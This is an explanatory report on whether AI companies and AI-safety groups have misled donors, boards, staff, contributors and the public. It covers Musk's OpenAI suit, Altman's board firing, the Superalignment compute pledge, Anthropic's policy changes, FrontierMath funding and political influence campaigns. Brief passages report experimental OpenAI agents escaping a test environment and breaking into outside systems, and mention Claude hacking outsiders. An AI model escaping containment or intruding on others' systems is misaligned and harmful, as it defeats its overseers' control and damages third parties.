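Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", which is roughly right. He also claimed that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which no court has found. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and accused her of handing out "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years. The discovery rule exists to prevent that, because the time limit for suing starts only when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the alleged harm. Musk lost because the jury thought OpenAI's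 conduct had not been hidden enough for the rule to save his claims.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026, perhaps partly because his case is unfinished. Federal courts generally make parties wait for a judgment on every claim before they appeal, and Gonzalez Rogers had put his antitrust claims into a later phase. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that he won an order in July that could lead her to consider those claims, though she has sounded sceptical.

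An appeal would be difficult. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeal judges would review Judge Gonzalez Rogers's decision, not the jury's. But when Musk found out is a question of fact, and appeal judges seldom overturn a trial judge's factual findings. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers hinted at this difficulty after the verdict.

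### The attorneys general

State attorneys general, rather than donors, are the main enforcers of a charity's purpose, and they act for the public. Until 1964, California let nobody else do this. Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI because it is incorporated there, and California's does because it has its headquarters there. Neither needs to show that they gave money or that anyone made them a promise.

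The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, reviewed OpenAI's plan to replace the capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, a company that issues ordinary shares but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The charity would have given up control under the version OpenAI proposed in December 2024. In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general's offices, OpenAI said the charity would keep control. On 28 October 2025, Jennings announced that she would not object to the revised plan, and Bonta signed an agreement with the company.

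The attorneys general's conditions mostly concern control and safety. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the charity's board can stop the company from releasing a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general notice before making major changes to its governance, and it promised Bonta to stay in California.

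These conditions give the public more than Musk's emails gave him, because they are written down and officials with legal powers can enforce them. One obvious weakness is that the two boards had mostly the same members when the deal was made, and directors who run a company may be slow to overrule themselves as trustees of a charity. The conditions also apply only to OpenAI's future conduct. Neither attorney general ruled on whether OpenAI had misled its donors, and neither made it return any gifts.

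At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the foundation's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, which makes the foundation one of the richest charities in the world. That is an extraordinarily good result for donors who wanted as much money as possible to go to good works, but not for those who wanted AGI to belong to a charity, since $200 billion is less than a quarter of the company. OpenAI replies that it could never have competed with Google on donations alone. That is probably true, but it could have told its donors so in 2017, while Musk was asking.

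## Have AI companies misled their own boards, safety staff and supporters?

Musk was already an outsider when OpenAI took most of the steps he sued over. Directors, safety researchers and early backers, who were much closer to the AI companies, have made similar complaints. OpenAI has admitted that its exit paperwork let it cancel equity that departing employees had already earned. Former colleagues have said under oath that Sam Altman was dishonest, which he denies, and unnamed sources say OpenAI broke a promise to give its safety team computing power. The complaints about Anthropic rest largely on what people remember of private conversations, but an outside reviewer has also judged that one of Anthropic's public reports understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research.

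### The board that fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity fired Altman. It announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" and had hindered its work, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The directors gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and OpenAI agreed to take him back four days after the firing. The directors relied on Altman for much of what they knew about the company, so he could have weakened their oversight just by leaving things out.

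Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Sam Altman, said in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

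Altman had a respectable reason for wanting Toner to leave. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and that he had at one point supported removing her. OpenAI's lawyer also asked him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. These facts may explain why Altman wanted Toner to leave, but they don't refute the charge that he lied to the other directors to get her off the board.

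Sutskever made the most detailed record of the complaints. He told the court in Musk's lawsuit that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the autumn of 2023 he sent the evidence to the three independent directors in a 52-page memo, using a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

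The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati had heard one story, about Altman's previous job, from another executive, and Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He said he had fully believed Murati but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced. Within days of the firing, he signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

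Murati did have first-hand knowledge. In recorded testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said he had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In her most specific example, Altman incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. He might have misunderstood the lawyers, and Murati now runs a rival company, but a false statement about a safety check is serious even if made by mistake.

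Two directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, described a wider problem. Toner testified that no single incident led to the firing, and that the directors had seen a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley said the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her testimony on this point is mainly evidence of what people told the board.

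Altman replied under oath that he "was not trying to deceive the board". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he called himself honest and trustworthy, criticised how the directors had removed him and said there had been "misunderstandings". He also said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations.

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing of Sam Altman. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. WilmerHale found that the old board's announcement had accurately given its reasons, and that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded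 that they were entitled to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale established that the directors believed Altman lacked candour, but the published findings leave open whether they were right. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, whether or not his conduct "mandated" removal. OODA Loop (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, the new chair, said the old board had acted in good faith.

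Toner and McCauley responded to the review by repeating what they had told investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). Altman conceded that he should have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care", which does not amount to admitting that he lied.

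The charge against Altman remains an allegation, though a well-supported one. Several senior people made it under oath, and Sutskever wrote his version down before the firing. The full WilmerHale report might show which of their examples are accurate, but OpenAI has kept it private.

### The price of speaking after leaving OpenAI

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which they earned, or "vested", over time. When they left, the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars, according to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024). A departing researcher who believed OpenAI was neglecting safety could therefore lose that equity by telling anyone.

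Piper reported this on 17 May 2024, the same week that two leaders of OpenAI's safety research resigned. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, said this was "on me" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

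Piper then published company documents that bore Altman's signature and gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew how managers were using those powers, though it makes ignorance harder to excuse. Altman has admitted that the provision existed, but whether he knew about it remains in dispute.

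On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people whose agreements also bound the company not to criticise them.

Altman's point that nobody had lost equity is a weak defence, because the threat could keep people quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Outsiders were also misinformed, because the secrecy clause kept them from learning how much money a complaint would cost a former employee. Job applicants, journalists and funders could reasonably have taken her silence as a sign that she had no serious complaint. The issue of what OpenAI's staff may tell outsiders arose again in October 2026, when the company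 dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the team, and OpenAI pledged to give it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The pledge mattered to researchers deciding whether to join, because many experiments on large models need a great many specialised chips.

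In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about half a dozen unnamed sources who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's total allocation never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Quartz.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that his team had been short of computing power. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its work into other research groups. The team had lasted ten months of the promised four years.

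The pledge's wording gave OpenAI some flexibility. If the company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, for example, the pledge would have covered 20,000 of them, which would have been only 5% of the total if it later had 400,000. OpenAI could also have planned to supply most of the computing power towards the end of the four years, in which case a low figure in the first year would not have broken the promise.

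But this can explain only so much. A 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. For that to equal a fifth of the July 2023 amount, the company's total would have had to grow tenfold to twentyfold in the ten months before the team closed, which is hard to believe. A plan to deliver most of the computing power later doesn't explain much either, because OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to receive it.

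OpenAI is still only alleged to have broken its pledge. Leike's public complaint supports the unnamed sources' claim that there was a shortage, but not the exact share they gave. The evidence that OpenAI's leaders never intended to keep the pledge is much weaker. They may have meant it in July 2023 and later preferred to use the chips for products.

### What Anthropic told its early supporters

Some early supporters of Anthropic believed it had promised not to push AI capabilities beyond what its competitors had already released. Many safety researchers thought a race between companies would leave too little time to make AI safe, so the assurance would have made it easier for them to invest in Anthropic or work there. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than its rivals' models, some of these early supporters felt misled.

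The most specific account concerns Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. LessWrong users have reported that a conversation with Dario Amodei left him thinking that Anthropic had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Some concluded that Amodei had lied to him. There is no public recording or written agreement, and readers were unsure when the conversation took place. The report is much stronger evidence of what Moskovitz understood than of what Amodei said.

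Anthropic's published wording was softer. In 2023, when explaining why it usually did not publish its research on making models more capable, it wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities" progress. One defender on LessWrong objected that this was a single line in a blog post and expressed a wish, not a commitment. Others thought supporters had misremembered a promise to stay at the frontier as a promise to stay behind it. People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier much.

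Anthropic did act on the idea at first. In the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it trained an early version of Claude and held it back from the public. According to one forum user's reconstruction, Anthropic meant to avoid pushing the frontier until about the middle of 2022 and changed its mind over the following year. If so, the assurance was true when supporters heard it in 2021, but those who joined later because of it had a right to know that it was out of date.

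Another user suspected that Anthropic knew about the misunderstanding and did not correct it because it helped with recruiting. This is speculation about motive, though Anthropic did have that incentive.

Amodei gave his side of the wider argument in October 2026, after the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of criticisms. He wrote that Anthropic had long pursued a "race to the top", setting an example that other companies have to follow, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he called that a lesson he had "learned repeatedly". Staying at the frontier without moving it forward is possible in principle but difficult when rivals keep releasing better models, and Amodei's argument gives Anthropic a reason to keep up with them.

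### The changing safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is better evidence than these conversations, because anyone can compare its versions. In the first version, published in 2023, the company divided models into danger levels and promised to work out the requirements for the fourth level before going ahead with models at the third. It later dropped this promise, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without having worked out the fourth-level requirements. Anthropic's web page on the policy's history did not highlight the change, though it linked to a marked-up copy that discussed it.

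Calvin's main complaint about the policy was that its third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI law SB 53 and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled a letter to Congress, since walked back, that blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on a misconfiguration.

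A company's promise to stop gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite it whenever stopping becomes expensive. But Anthropic published the new policy, and anyone who read it could see that the old commitment was gone. Supporters who joined because of that commitment have good reason to feel let down, even if nobody deceived them.

### How fast was AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

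Anthropic's current policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The danger is that models could help build better models faster than anyone can make them safe.

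Anthropic reported in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in a private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

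Anthropic gave the private version to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, along with internal data and interviews with staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, though it accepts access and free use of their models. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

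METR, a formal reviewer with unusual access, was judging the report's accuracy, not anyone's intentions. "Not yet by a factor of 2" matched Anthropic's best estimate. But readers wanted to know whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold, and it told them it had not while privately considering it plausible that it had. The company could have published that doubt without revealing any technical secret.

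The numbers were also uncertain. In a companion assessment, most of METR's team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but said they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. That estimate covers a later period, so it can't show that Anthropic's August wording was false when written.

Readers cannot check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

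Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting the reviewer, showing it the less flattering version and letting it publish a critical conclusion. In August the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had praised the company for disclosing alarming things it did not have to reveal. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

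### When does a changed plan become a deception?

AI companies work in a field that changes every few months, so some of their promises will turn out to be unwise. A company that drops such a promise deceives people if it knowingly lets them keep relying on it.

If OpenAI's leaders had decided in October 2023 to keep most of the Superalignment team's chips for products, they might have owed the existing team an apology, but they would not have deceived it when they made the 20% pledge in July. A manager who then used that pledge to recruit a researcher in November would have deceived her. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know when the leaders made the decision and what recruits heard afterwards. Kahn's sources described the refusals, but these dates are still missing.

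The dispute about Anthropic and the frontier has the same gap, and people also disagree about what the original promise was. Supporters are partly responsible if they mistook a stated wish for a commitment. One LessWrong user concluded that people should not trust unenforceable assurances from those who stand to gain by breaking them. That is sensible advice for investors, who can ask for a contract, but it is less useful to a young researcher choosing her first job, who can hardly ask a company to put its strategy in her employment contract.

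Anthropic can correct a misunderstanding much more easily than its supporters can guard against one. By March 2024, forum users were publicly asking the company to clarify whether it intended to push the frontier. A short answer would have let employees and applicants decide whether they still wanted to work there. Anthropic could also have listed the dropped promise about fourth-level requirements on its policy page, where people who remembered the original would have seen it.

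## Have people been kept from knowing who pays for AI-safety work?

They have at least once. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write problems for FrontierMath, a test of AI's mathematical ability, and did not tell many of them that an AI company, OpenAI, was paying for it. OpenAI would also own the problems and see most of the answers. Epoch has admitted that it should have told them. Critics also accuse AI-safety campaigners of hiding their backers from politicians and the public, but the critics' evidence comes mostly from public funding pages, election filings and job histories.

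### The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath

Epoch is a non-profit that measures how fast AI is improving, and its largest donor is Coefficient Giving. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of math problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. The problems were new and unpublished, so the answers should not have been in models' training data. Leading models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems.

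Epoch had more than 60 contributors, according to The Decoder, and asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and keep the FrontierMath problems out of emails and shared online editors. A contractor later wrote on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most contributors seemed to think the answers would stay private and only Epoch would run the test.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that had scored just over 25% on Epoch's benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, and the new line did not reveal that OpenAI could see the problems. The contractor raised this in January 2025, having heard it second-hand. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed it in a reply and apologised.

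Epoch AI gave its terms with OpenAI later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had both the questions and the solutions. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Besiroglu's apology had given the impression that this set already existed.

Besiroglu had also written that the contract "specifically prevented us" from disclosing who paid and who had access. Epoch later described a narrower restriction, under which it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked for permission before the November announcement and got it only shortly before the o3 launch. But the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it told only some of them. The contract therefore explains why the early versions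 of the paper did not name OpenAI, but not why many of the mathematicians did not know that any AI company was involved.

### What access can do to a test score

A company could train its model on the problems, so that the model remembers answers instead of working them out. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do this. Readers told him to get the promise in writing, though one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

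A company can also gain from a test without training on it. Suppose it builds twenty versions of a model, each able to solve about 20% of such problems, and tries them all on the same hundred problems. If their scores differ only by luck, the best version will probably get around 27%. A company that keeps that version and publishes its score has overstated the model's ability by about a third. It could also use the test to decide which design changes to keep, and so make real progress faster than rivals without access. It can do neither if it hands one finished model to an outside examiner.

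OpenAI denied both. A timeline by the EA Forum user bruce quotes an OpenAI staff member as writing that the company did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 "at all". The staff member wrote that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but would not vouch for it without an independent test. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that AGI is near, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

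When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a version that used more computing power, possibly on a different selection of problems, so Epoch's result does not prove cheating. A fairer check is to compare a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on those Epoch holds back. Epoch did this for two later OpenAI models in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* (the tier with the hardest problems) and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

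| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Among the hardest problems, both models did worse on those OpenAI had solutions to, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. The samples are small and the results can't rule out that access inflated o3's scores, but they give no sign that it inflated the later ones.

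Some contributors had a complaint that didn't depend on whether the scores were honest. One LessWrong commenter argued that people had written problems to help the world notice dangerous AI abilities, but had instead given OpenAI a target to improve against. Another thought FrontierMath did more good than harm by informing the public, but agreed that Epoch had made a mistake. Either way, the mathematicians should have been able to decide for themselves before doing the work.

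Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start, and to publish both. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's web page, now carries a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch's *Funders* page names donors who gave $70,000 or more and lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It gives amounts for most of the donations but not for the contracts, so readers still can't see what OpenAI paid. One LessWrong commenter estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

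### Fellows in Congress

Accusations of hidden influence in politics often fail to distinguish funding from coordination. Funding is disclosed if an outsider can find out who paid, even if it takes some effort. Campaigners who share drafts, hire one another's former staff and time their announcements together are coordinating, as trade unions and business lobbies do. They deceive people only if they deny coordinating or pretend to have no connection to one another.

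*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), the best-known early report, described how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarised this as "covertly" wielding influence. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on long-term dangers instead of rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

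Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute, a non-profit that places technology experts in government. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that the fellowship does not exist to promote any particular policy and that it does not consider applicants' political views when selecting fellows.

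Stretton's objection is reasonable, but it would apply just as well if every fellow openly named the funder. Horizon's reply doesn't fully answer it, since a funder can influence Congress just by choosing which subject to supply experts on. To justify the word "covertly", a critic would need to show concealment, such as an office that was not told who paid its fellow. AI companies have paid for fellows too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science placed its own AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

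The Washington Examiner's later report, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, made a similar charge about the White House. Ben Buchanan, a former adviser there, replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper also reported that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit from those shares himself, but a charity that kept them would have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

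### The charges of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. A week later about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026), an article in the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use such events to win support for a slowdown.

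Wang's evidence concerns two non-profits that helped with the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. One Guidelight leader has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and worked until 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Another Guidelight leader gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from Public First, a group financed mainly by Anthropic. Encode's backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

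These ties are real, but they were not secret. The letter acknowledged help from the two groups, which it called independent, and Encode names its supporters on its website. The FTX connection is remote, because FTX had collapsed more than a year before the Guidelight leader joined Longview. Wang mostly documents disclosed funding and ordinary coordination. To show premeditation, he would need a plan or message from before the break-in became public.

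He has a better point about Public First, though he doesn't develop it. American non-profits of its type generally don't have to name their donors publicly. Outsiders know about Anthropic's donation because Anthropic announced it, and a donor who wanted to stay anonymous probably could have.

Wang also observes that the two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, had received donations from Anthropic. Lieu's record suggests that the July break-in is a simpler explanation for his bill. In 2024 he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced AI, and said he would first have to know what harm it was trying to prevent. The break-in gave him an example, and he cited it when he announced his bill.

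Funding can deserve attention even when nobody hides it. Stan reported that Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the break-in, is funded mainly by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, which has close personal ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest rival. Readers of an investigation into OpenAI should know about those ties, and the information is available to them.

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning in a post that AI companies were gambling with human survival. More than 100 million people read it within a day, according to Ben Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, alleges that the resignation was part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". He says the researcher had attended a London college of political technology that reportedly took EA money,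 and had received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Goertzel calls the exact sum "online gossip" but says the scholarship programme certainly existed.

The researcher wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", and Goertzel himself thinks the man's fear of AI "seems heartfelt". A scholarship from four years earlier is poor evidence that anyone arranged the resignation, especially since he left two months before his equity vested. His history would matter more if he had told people that his work at the AI companies first made him afraid. Goertzel believes he gave that impression, which would make leaving out his history misleading, but this remains an allegation.

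The Trump administration's accusations were broader. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in mid-September the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks described EA-linked organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. A memo by an outside Trump adviser then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports the adviser's claim that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the EA network and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". The quoted passages concern beliefs and family ties, not secret payments.

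In 2025, Daniela Amodei said of EA, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, called EA "not a theme of the organization". Amodei may be describing her own views accurately, since EA has no formal membership. Askell's statement is harder to accept because many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had EA ties. Journalists have reported the connection many times, but an outsider who relied on Askell's statement would underestimate it.

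Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", in a story republished by eNCA. Nolan and Forlini suggest instead that opponents of regulation are behind the attacks and want to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to new laws. That worry now extends far beyond people paid by EA groups. Nolan and Forlini cite a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

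### Money against regulation

Opponents of AI regulation coordinate too. In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loose lobbying campaign against strict rules for advanced models, with help from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. The campaign was no more deceptive than Guidelight and Encode's help with the open letter.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supported AI regulation, announced a run for Congress in late 2025. A political committee called Think Big spent more than $4.4 million against him, according to election filings cited in the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. Think Big belongs to Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI laws and had declared Bores its main target more than a year before the election. Think Big's advertisements accused him of "enabling ICE", the immigration enforcement agency, because he had once worked for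 the software company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir.

The network disclosed its spending and was open about whom it wanted to beat. But a voter who saw only those advertisements would have thought the sponsors objected to Bores's links with immigration enforcement, when they opposed him over AI. The advertisements were more misleading than anything Wang documents about *Pacing the Frontier*, whose organisers asked openly for what they wanted.

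The Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank that urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly, had not disclosed who sat on its board. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) revealed that one member was a major Democratic donor with a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, which could profit from looser rules. This was a failure of disclosure, because a congressional aide reading Searchlight's advice could not have known of her interest. It does not prove that she paid for or shaped the advice.

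Paid influencers would be harder to spot than either, because viewers assume that someone talking to a phone camera is giving her own opinion. American election rules generally require a campaign group to report what it spends, but they don't require the influencer to tell her audience that she was paid. If an AI company hired her through a consultant to argue against regulation, or an AI-safety charity hired her to argue for it, her followers might never learn who was paying her.

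## How have members been manipulated inside small groups?

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath could stop working for Epoch once they learned who was paying. Leaving is harder for someone who lives with her employer, or whose friends all belong to the group she works for. The people around her can also influence how she judges her situation.

Four cases have become public, and the evidence for them is very uneven. The Center for Applied Rationality admitted mishandling a complaint against a man who, it concluded, had manipulated its staff. Some former members of Leverage Research described psychological pressure there, while others remember it fondly. Two former employees accused Nonlinear of mistreating them, and Nonlinear disputes most of their claims. Police connect six deaths to a group known as the Zizians, but no court has examined how its alleged leader influenced the other members.

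### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research, a non-profit, in 2011. It was based in the San Francisco Bay Area, studied psychology and society, and was close to several of EA's founders before they drifted apart. It later restructured and changed its focus, so people usually call the earlier organisation Leverage 1.0.

In September 2021 a LessWrong user published *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a list of things that people near the group had known for years but nobody had written down in one place. According to the post, members aimed to save the world and to gain the power they would need to do it, and they held Anders in unusually high regard. The user posted it then because Leverage was seeking money in a new field, where donors were unlikely to have heard the gossip.

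Members practised "debugging", sessions in which one person examined another's beliefs and motives to remove whatever was holding that person back. Critics objected that the person asking the questions often had power over the other's job. For example, if a researcher admitted to her manager in a session that she was afraid of being ordinary, the manager could later use that fear to talk her out of resigning.

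A former member published a much longer account that October. She described lasting distress after she left and a climate of fear towards the end, when some members believed they could harm one another's minds by hidden means. She also wrote that Anders asked her at least three times to sign an agreement restricting what members could share, and told her she was the only one who had not signed. Readers compared this with the Center for Applied Rationality, where, according to a staff member, nobody had to promise not to criticise the organisation.

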